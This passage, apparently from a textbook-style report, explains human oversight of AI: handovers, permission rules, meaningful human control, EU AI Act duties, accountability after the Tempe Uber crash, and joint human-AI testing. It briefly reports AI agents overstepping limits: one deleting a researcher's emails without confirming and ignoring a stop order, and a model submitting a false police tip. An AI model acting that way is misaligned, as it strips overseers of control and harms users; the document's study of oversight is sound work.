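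The programming experiment suggests that vigilance fades quickly. When a task had just failed visibly, participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects in the next task. When a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect, they fixed only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but Dissanayake and colleagues found that the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

The software can help people notice problems by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. These questions don't protect against errors that the software makes with confidence.

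Supervision can also end in a late, abrupt handover, as when the autopilot compensates for ice until it no longer can. Suppose the grid assistant tries one plan after another and gives up at 14:16, leaving the operator two minutes to do nine minutes' work. The assistant should instead hand over while the operator still has time to take over, here by 14:09, even if it might have found a solution at 14:12. It should also tell the operator what it has tried and what state it has left the network in.

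Stopping the system can be dangerous too. Lou and colleagues point out that an AI agent's course of action takes shape as it runs, so it is unclear how anyone can intervene midway. If an operator halts a five-step switching sequence after the third step, two regions may depend on one line. The plan should therefore mark where the operator can safely stop and show how to return to the last safe point.

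### Limits set in advance

Setting limits lets people make the important decisions before the pressure starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group decided on every action. The second decided only on actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven that went beyond the request. The third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

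The group with rules did worst, blocking 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed every action and 54% for those who relied on the model's referrals. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, while people who reviewed every action approved 40%.

Yan's results don't show why, though people may have felt their rules already protected them. Some members of the rules group also joined after random assignment had ended, and the difference from the second group was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered, but people rarely chose them.

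Grid engineers are better placed than the participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* to set firm limits, because they can test them on past cases. For example, they might let an assistant switch lines by itself unless the change would leave a hospital on a single line. But limits can't anticipate everything, and the participants described agents that did more than they had asked while staying within their permissions. The software must also enforce the limits, because an agent may not follow instructions. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails without confirming and did not stop when told to.

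The arrangements work best in combination. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layering them according to the stakes. On the grid, the assistant could make small, reversible changes within fixed limits while an operator supervises. It would need approval for any plan that gives up redundancy, and a fallback would apply if nobody responded in time.

### Meaningful human control

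These arrangements concern what a person does at a given moment. *Meaningful human control* is a broader idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
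- **Tracing:** its behaviour traces back to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates both conditions with Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, which some ration shops use to check who may collect subsidised food. When the system wrongly turned people away, it failed to track the constitutional commitment to food. It also failed the tracing condition, because no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the refusal.

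Suppose a grid operator gives a hospital priority, but none of the program's penalties reflects this. The program's plans then fail to track the operator's reasons, even if the operator approves a plan. Tracing fails if the operator doesn't know that the program doesn't account for late repairs, while the developers who do know have no say in how the company uses the program.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action, and such approval may not satisfy either one if the person is clicking "yes" for the fiftieth time. A system that acts alone within well-chosen limits could meet both. It is harder to decide whose reasons the system should track, because the operator may want fewer switching moves, the company lower costs and the regulator equal treatment of producers.

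In 2022, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the two conditions into four properties that designers can work towards. The grid examples here are illustrations:

| Property | On the grid |
|---|---|
| Explicit boundaries on the morally significant situations in which the AI may act | The assistant never switches lines that a hospital depends on |
| People and AI have compatible pictures of the situation | Both have the late repair on record |
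| People have the ability and authority to match their responsibility | An operator who must decide by 14:18 gets the alert by 14:09 |
| Each AI action links to people who are aware of their responsibility | The log names who set the limits and who approved the plan |

A design team can use the properties to know what to look for, but it still has to determine how much is enough, such as how many minutes an operator needs.

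### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes oversight a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the organisation that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

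- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, migration and border authorities.

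Sterz and colleagues found that an almost final version of this list covered power and knowledge fairly well but barely addressed intentions. It also left out timing and the need to understand the system's inputs. A grid tool could have override and stop buttons and still not raise its alert until 14:10, although its provider would then struggle to call the oversight "effective". *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) objected that the original proposal put little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities, and argued that it might fail in front-line public services such as the police. The final Act partly addresses this in Article 26, which requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

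Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The Annex III uses include critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

A grid assistant may or may not count as high-risk. AI for electricity supply is high-risk if it is a "safety component". The amended Act excludes systems used only for the non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance or performance optimisation, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. If a tool suggests cheaper layouts, which an operator then simulates, its provider could argue that it is not high-risk, but this would be much harder to argue for a tool that moves switches itself.

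Systems already in service when the rules start to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A control room could therefore use an existing assistant for years without Article 14 applying to it.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

The researcher Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules like this can do harm. Green examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms and found that many relied on human oversight. As Sterz and colleagues summarise the criticism, training and confidence scores don't reliably stop people from relying on a system too much or too little. An oversight rule can then legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can point to the person in charge without fixing the flaws. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can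 oversee a system before relying on oversight as a safeguard.

The coding data strengthen this argument, because a company could have cited its testers as protection against dangerous commands even though they let 86% of those commands through. Sterz and colleagues also point out that people are left to check an AI that was meant to improve on their judgement, an irony similar to Bainbridge's.

Sterz and colleagues reply that critics shouldn't dismiss oversight before anyone has defined what makes it effective. In some studies, operators did catch automated errors, and design can make this more likely. In one method, the machine produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides. Otherwise, a person chooses. This made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. Sterz and colleagues also warn lawmakers against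 requiring "effective" oversight without defining it.

Institutional review can't replace the operator either, because a committee that approves a grid assistant in March can't know that a repair will run late in July. But this is a reason to keep operators only if they have such information and enough time to use it. Green's demand for evidence still holds, and a grid company could meet it by measuring what share of faulty plans its operators stop in the minutes they have. If they stop one in seven, the company's safety calculations should assume that the other six in seven get through.

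## Assigning accountability

An operator who has eight minutes to do nine minutes of work will sometimes approve a faulty plan. If a town then loses power, someone has to answer for it. An organisation should decide who that is before it starts using the tool, because after an accident everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

### Cause, task, accountability and liability

Suppose the grid assistant proposes a plan that uses a line still under repair, the operator approves it, and the town goes dark. "Who is responsible?" sounds like one question, but it can mean four things:

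- **Cause:** What produced the blackout? The faulty plan, the operator's approval and the missing repair report all contributed.
- **Task:** Who had which job? The assistant had to find a plan, and the operator had to check it.
- **Accountability:** Who must justify the outcome and bear its consequences? The grid company answers to the regulator, and a manager may have to answer within the company for how little time operators get.
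- **Legal liability:** Who must pay or face punishment? A court decides this, or the parties settle.

An AI system can cause an outcome and be assigned a task, but at present it can't bear a sanction, because it has no money to pay compensation and no licence or liberty to lose. The company can retrain it or switch it off, which may prevent another blackout but doesn't compensate the town for the last one. A legislature could give AI systems legal status and require a compensation fund for each one, but people or companies would still have to provide the money.

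### When nobody answers, or the wrong person does

It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could know about and control. This principle is easy to apply to an ordinary machine. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for using it, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else.

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that this arrangement fails for machines that keep learning while in use. In one example, a lift system that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which seemed unrealistic, or face a *responsibility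 gap*, where nobody has enough control over the machine to be fairly held responsible for the harm it causes.

The argument is more convincing about blame than about accountability. The manufacturer could not have foreseen that particular wait, but it could have foreseen that a lift that learns by trial and error would sometimes make mistakes. Matthias calls such errors unavoidable, and concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might answer for selling the lift without a proper warning. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the missed meeting, but whoever chose to install the lift can still agree in advance to investigate complaints and pay for losses.

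Accountability gaps also arise simply because nobody assigned responsibility. Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which welfare recipients to re-examine for fraud, and in 2019 the model prompted 22% of the city's fraud investigations. Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* that the city's auditors found no clearly assigned responsibility for the system as a whole. Journalists later found that the model, which had never officially left its pilot stage, performed poorly and selected people from vulnerable groups more often than expected.

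The opposite failure is to blame a person who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this failure after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the person nearest the accident takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and paid less attention to the plant's managers, who had kept the reactor running for weeks with a pipe that kept clogging. Elish chose a few famous accidents and studied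 how people talked about them, so the paper shows how blame can shift but not how often it does.

### The Tempe crash

Elish's paper opens with a crash from the year before. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over if necessary.

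The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. This timeline follows NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
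| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, but never identifies her as a pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Tracks her without predicting her path | The car leaves a bend, and an attentive driver could now see her |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer |

The software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions. It also had no way to represent a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and Uber trained its operators to deal with such pedestrians.

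Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. If the hardest braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake that hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking system because the Volvo's radar might interfere with the test equipment. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

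NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had looked down for nearly a third of the trip while a phone streamed video, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. But the investigators also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed:

- About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, partly so that it could run more cars.
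- Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the inward-facing cameras. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the preceding year, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings.
- Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in the field.

The investigators also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs.

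These findings did not determine who was liable. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Wamsley (2019) reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that Herzberg's family settled with Uber soon after the crash. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor wrote in a letter that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the letter gave no further reasons. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Wamsley that the letter did not exonerate Uber.

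Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that putting her in the car alone had made an eventual crash inevitable.

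Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She had several seconds to act, and watching the road was her main job, so it was reasonable to hold her accountable for not doing it. But she had no say in Uber's decisions to suppress braking, disable the Volvo system and remove the second operator, and Uber faced no criminal charge. The NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber relied on an operator to do this and should have expected that to fail.

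Uber's later changes show how much had been in its power. It put a second person back in each car, added a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and let the software brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also set up a separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop. When Uber simulated the accident with its newer software, the simulated car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

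### Naming who answers, decision by decision

An organisation can look for such mismatches before an accident. The procedure has five steps:

1. **List the decisions.** Include the ones that managers and engineers make long before an emergency, such as buying the tool, setting its limits, staffing the shift and installing an update.
2. **Name four parties for each decision:** who decides, who can stop it, who must be told and who answers for the result. Use a named post with a deputy, because "the team" can't attend an inquiry.
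3. **Check the last name.** Could this person have known about the danger, and could they have changed the outcome in the time they had? If the answer to either is no, give them the information, time or authority they lack, or make someone else accountable.
4. **Keep records that allow reconstruction.** They should include the AI's version, its inputs and output, what the person saw and when, what they did, and who had set the limits. To test them, have someone who wasn't there reconstruct an old case.
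5. **Plan the response to harm.** Decide who will investigate, tell the people affected and arrange compensation.

The Tempe recordings were precise enough to time a steering wheel movement to a fiftieth of a second. A supervisor who had watched them earlier might have prevented the crash, so someone also needs to review the records regularly.

The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital trial that provides a realistic case to practise on. Patients at an outpatient reception spoke mainly to an audio chatbot. When the software detected an uncertain answer, a nurse immediately reviewed or changed it. Patients were more satisfied than with nurses alone. But the software failed to flag six of the 40 answers that researchers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful.

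Suppose a hospital adopts such a chatbot, puts a senior nurse in charge of it as "safety lead", and has the nurse on duty sign off every conversation. Its table might begin like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Who can stop it | Who must be told | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the chatbot at reception | Hospital director | Director or safety lead | Staff and patients | Director |
| Set how uncertain an answer must be before a nurse sees it | Safety lead | Safety lead | Nurses on duty | Safety lead |
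| Answer a flagged question | Nurse | Nurse | Patient | Nurse |
| Answer an unflagged question | Chatbot | Nobody | Nobody | Nurse |

The last row fails the check. The nurse would answer for messages that never reached them, including the six in 40 that the software missed. A corrected row could look like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Who can stop it | Who must be told | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
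| Answer an unflagged question | Chatbot, on topics the safety lead has approved | Patient, by asking for a nurse; safety lead, by suspending the chatbot | Safety lead, through a daily sample of answers; any patient who received a harmful one | Safety lead |

The hospital can put the safety lead's name in the last column, but the lead can answer for unflagged messages only with time to read the samples and the power to suspend the chatbot. Otherwise the hospital has only moved the crumple zone to someone more senior, who could be blamed for failures they had no means to prevent. If the director refuses to provide staff for sampling, the table should record that decision and the director's name.

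El Arab and colleagues propose a similar scheme that sets out what the AI may do, who has authority over it, what evidence supports its use, and who investigates failures and provides a remedy. Anyone accountable for a risk should also be able to control it. They stress that nobody has validated the scheme. Their review of 28 reports on AI agents and related systems in nursing, most of them from 2026, found no empirical evaluation of accountability or redress after an AI error. In one system, a registered nurse had to review and attest every pre-procedure call an AI made to patients. El Arab and colleagues point out that a signature doesn't show whether the nurse had enough time or information to use this checkpoint.

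The hospitals may have had arrangements that the reports didn't mention. The case for an accountability table rests on accident investigations and common sense, not on any trial.

### Two cases from 2026

The column for who must be told is easy to neglect, as an incident in Philadelphia shows. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covered such actions on real websites.

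The website's operators had marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of these actions minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". The two positions are compatible, since a harmless tip can still reveal a bad process. Anthropic was running the model, so there was no responsibility gap. But a company can't warn anyone about an action it hasn't noticed, so a rule about whom to tell must also set a deadline and assign someone to check the logs. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

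Far less is certain about the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

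The AI was Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a human makes the final decision and that he does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

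These statements could all be true. Software can work as designed on old data, and a person can approve the result. Knowing that a person made the decision doesn't settle who should be held accountable, because that also depends on what the person saw and how long they had. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, but many people may have worked in parallel, so we can't tell from the average how much checking any one target received. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, warn of "moral outsourcing", where people under stress leave ethical judgement to a system that seems objective. Only the records of who approved the target, what information they had and what warnings they had received could show whether that happened at Minab.

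### How blame affects the willingness to overrule AI

People who expect to answer for a decision also think about how it will look afterwards. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that disagreeing with an AI can look very bad.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public. They read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality and whom the patient's side was now suing. Some versions mentioned no AI, while others said that an AI had found the abnormality or had missed it too. In the case of a missed brain bleed, the share who sided against the radiologist was:

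| What jurors read | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Some of the extra blame is fair, because an AI's warning gives a radiologist more reason to look again. But jurors may also have assumed that the AI is nearly always right. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that many people think of AI as "magic". He says that learning about its errors made jurors more sympathetic to radiologists who disagree with it.

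The way the radiologist works also affects how people judge them. In a second experiment, which the same group published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled an AI and missed a bleed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Some designers recommend that people answer before the AI does to protect their judgement, and this may therefore also protect them in court. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, that this makes reading take longer.

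Both experiments used short hypothetical cases. Real jurors hear lawyers and expert witnesses and argue with one another, so the percentages are a poor guide to actual verdicts. The comparisons between versions of a case are more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version.

Neither experiment measured what radiologists do, but the incentive to agree with the AI is clear. A radiologist who wrongly overrules the AI risks a lawsuit, while one who accepts a false alarm usually just orders another test, and the patient bears the worry and discomfort. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, told Penn State that these pressures discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, fear of blame would make people follow more of the AI's correct answers (raising *a*) but also more of its wrong ones (lowering *b*), so it would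 do the most damage where people are there to catch the AI's mistakes.

An employer has control over its own inquiries, though not over juries. If it investigates only the cases in which staff wrongly overruled the AI, staff will learn to agree with the AI. The employer should also investigate cases in which staff followed a wrong answer from the AI, and judge both kinds of case by what the person knew at the time. Records of the AI's error rate and of the person's first, independent judgement would help with both.

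### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act gives duties to *deployers*, the organisations that use an AI system, as well as to the providers that develop it. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and normally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and tell workers before it uses the system in their workplace. These duties cover much of the accountability table, but they don't require the deployer to check whether each person held accountable had enough control.

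Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The deployer must explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. This is close to Buijsman's view that people must be able to explain the decision, even if they can't explain the AI. Someone who loses a welfare benefit may be able to use this right, but a household that loses power can't, because the right excludes critical infrastructure.

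Both articles depend on the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems. A company that waits until those rules apply to start keeping logs will have no logs to help it reconstruct an earlier accident.

Compensation falls under other laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product don't have to prove that its manufacturer was careless, and a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Each country's own law still governs claims that a hospital used a sound product carelessly. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

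In the United States, malpractice law varies from state to state, and precedents accumulate slowly because most cases end in private settlements and the rest can take years. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the *Nature Health* study, told AJMC (2026) that he expects AI developers to be better able to shield themselves from liability. A hospital should therefore check the supplier's contract against its accountability table, because a clause that releases the developer from liability can leave a doctor responsible for a fault that only the developer could have found.

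## Testing the person and the AI together

Deciding who is accountable for a faulty plan doesn't tell us how many faulty plans that person will stop, and neither does testing the person and the AI separately. In the earlier example, the operator alone gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and the AI alone gets 900, but together they could get anywhere from 700 to 1,000 right.

Information can also get lost between the person and the AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models that received the full scenario named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and a control group using whatever they normally would at home did better than the people using the models. In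 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but people often left it out of their answers. All three models are now old, but a newer one would still depend on what people tell it.

For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected the conversations that Riedl and Weidmann later analysed. The stronger of their two models was 25 percentage points more accurate than the weaker one when tested alone, but only five to nine points more accurate when people used it. The researchers also tried to predict joint accuracy on each question from people's accuracy alone and the model's accuracy alone. The correlation between predicted and actual joint accuracy was 0.55 to 0.63, so the separate scores explained only 30–40% of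 the variation, though some of the rest was measurement noise.

Testing staff without the AI doesn't reliably show who will work best with it, either. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that at least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI is unrelated to how well they do alone.

### The nursing experiment

Since 2020, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University have run what they call *Joint Activity Testing*. Woods proposed in 1985 that designers judge the person and the machine as one system. The group's largest test, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, included 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses.

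Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient, on a scale up to 10. The display always showed vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI added:

- nothing;
- a prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, shown as a solid red bar;
- annotations that highlighted relevant data;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

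*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account of their study, reports that participants did 53–67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading.

These percentages compare changes in concern with how well people without AI told emergencies from other cases. If they rate emergencies at 7 and other patients at 3, a result 100% worse is a shift of four points in the wrong direction. That would lower an emergency's rating from 7 to 3, the same as a patient who is fine.

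Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the red bar "swept everything else away". The AI struggled with cases that nurses found easy, so the two had looked complementary when judged separately. But a misleading prediction led participants to misjudge those easy cases too.

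This would not have shown up in an average. Suppose every case were at one of the two extremes, with a loss of 108% in the one case out of five where the AI misled people and a gain of 60% in the rest. A hospital that reported only the average would record an improvement of about 26%.

The most extreme results come from only a few of the ten cases, so they show how badly a misleading prediction can affect people but not how often it will. Participants also rated their concern without treating any patients, and 12 nurses are too few to show whether licensed staff are better at resisting misleading predictions.

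Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) sets out two minimum requirements for safety-critical work. Organisations should measure people and AI together, and across the whole range of AI performance, from strong to weak. AI Frontiers adds a third rule, that evaluations should also help people recognise and recover from failures nobody expected. Patching the faults a test reveals is not enough, because every test misses some faults and a patch can introduce new ones.

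The third rule is a reason to test again after fixing a known fault, not to leave the fault in place. The researchers concede that their method is slow and expensive and requires expertise. It is also needed in addition to their design heuristics, since Rayo says that a technology that does well on those probably still isn't ready.

### How to run a joint test

A grid company could test its assistant in six steps:

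1. **Choose cases by how well the AI handles them.** Include plans that are excellent, mediocre and badly wrong, and make sure some of the bad ones look convincing. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, deliberately used difficult cases to look for both better diagnoses and over-reliance.
2. **Run three comparisons on the same cases:** operators alone, the AI alone, and both together. Assign cases at random, and don't let anyone see the same case twice.
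3. **Keep the AI's version fixed, and run it several times.** Its answers may vary. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, also advise measuring the AI alone with the strongest cheap strategy, not just the plainest. If asking the AI to check its own plan removes half the errors, a person who removes the same half has added nothing.
4. **Record time and workload as well as accuracy.** The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, includes task completion time in CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*. Some trials should have two alerts arriving together, because an operator who can check one plan in time may not manage two.
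5. **Use many cases for each person.** Peh and colleagues point to research on practical examinations, which found that someone's score depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get.
6. **Report each kind of case separately,** and only then the average, weighted by how often each kind occurs in real work.

With invented figures, the report might look like this:

| Kind of case | Share of real work | AI alone right | Operator alone right | Together right |
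|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's plan is sound | 90% | 100% | 78% | 95% |
| The plan is wrong and the fault is easy to see | 8% | 0% | 80% | 75% |
| The plan is wrong but convincing | 2% | 0% | 80% | 35% |
| **All real work** | 100% | 90% | 78% | 92% |

The bottom row shows that operators and AI together do better than either alone, but on the convincing errors, operators go from 80% right to 35%. If those errors are the ones that cause blackouts, the company should redesign the display or have operators work those cases out first. Peh and colleagues cap the score when there is a serious failure, so that good answers elsewhere can't make up for it.

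### Planting errors

An AI that rarely fails is hard to test with ordinary cases. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, 500 cases will contain about five errors. If operators catch two of them, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%. Collecting 100 natural errors would take about 10,000 cases.

Testers can plant errors instead. Suppose they mix 100 faulty outputs with 400 correct ones. Reviewers catch 40 of the faulty outputs and wrongly overturn 20 of the correct ones, which is 5%. The second column applies the same rates to real work:

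| | Test with 500 cases | 10,000 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI alone | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 40 | 40 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 60 | 60 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overturned | 20 of 400 | 495 of 9,900 |
| **Errors with reviewers** | **80** | **555** |

The reviewers look useful in the test, where they reduce the number of errors by a fifth. In real work, the same reviewers, catching errors and overturning correct outputs at the same rates, leave more than five times as many errors as the AI makes alone, because they see 99 correct outputs for every faulty one. At these rates, review reduces the number of errors only if the AI is wrong in more than about 11% of cases. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, reviewers who still caught 40 errors could overturn no more than about one correct output in 250 without increasing the total number of errors.

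This calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Errors that testers invent may be more obvious, so errors from the AI's own past are better.
- Reviewers always put right the errors they catch, and always replace a correct output they overturn with a wrong one. If they sometimes replace a sound plan with another sound plan, the 495 is too high.
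- All mistakes are equally serious. If a missed error could black out a town and an unnecessary objection only costs a redispatch, the review is worthwhile once a missed error does more than about 12 times as much harm.
- The reviewers behave in real work as they did in the test.

Chance also affects the measured rate. With 20 wrong objections in 400, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%, or roughly 300 to 750 overturned outputs in real work. Even 300 is far more than the 40 errors caught.

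### Separating ability from the tendency to object

A reviewer can catch more errors simply by objecting more often. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates that tendency from the ability to tell right from wrong outputs. Let *H* be the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer rejects and *F* the share of correct outputs they reject. Then:

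Ability: *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Threshold: *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64. A *d′* of zero means the reviewer rejects faulty and correct outputs equally often. A positive *c* means the reviewer leans toward accepting outputs, and a negative *c* means the reviewer leans toward rejecting them.

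The reviewers in the example have a *d′* of 1.39 and a *c* of 0.95. Someone who catches 70 of the 100 errors but also overturns 76 of the 400 correct outputs looks more vigilant, but their *d′* is practically the same, at 1.40. They object more readily, with a *c* of 0.18, and are no better at telling which outputs are wrong.

Clear instructions or a change in how the organisation treats mistakes can shift people's threshold, but raising *d′* requires something that helps them tell good outputs from bad, such as knowledge of where the AI fails or information the AI lacks.

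Berger and colleagues used this approach to find out why people had made poor use of AI advice. They defined a hit the other way round, as following correct advice, so a positive *c* in their analysis means people were reluctant to follow the AI. On average, people in their datasets switched to a disagreeing AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These average rates give a *d′* of only about 0.43.

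The remedy differed between datasets. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87%, so following it more often would have helped a great deal. People judging book reviews were slightly more accurate than the AI and had a nearly neutral threshold, so they mainly needed to get better at recognising its mistakes.

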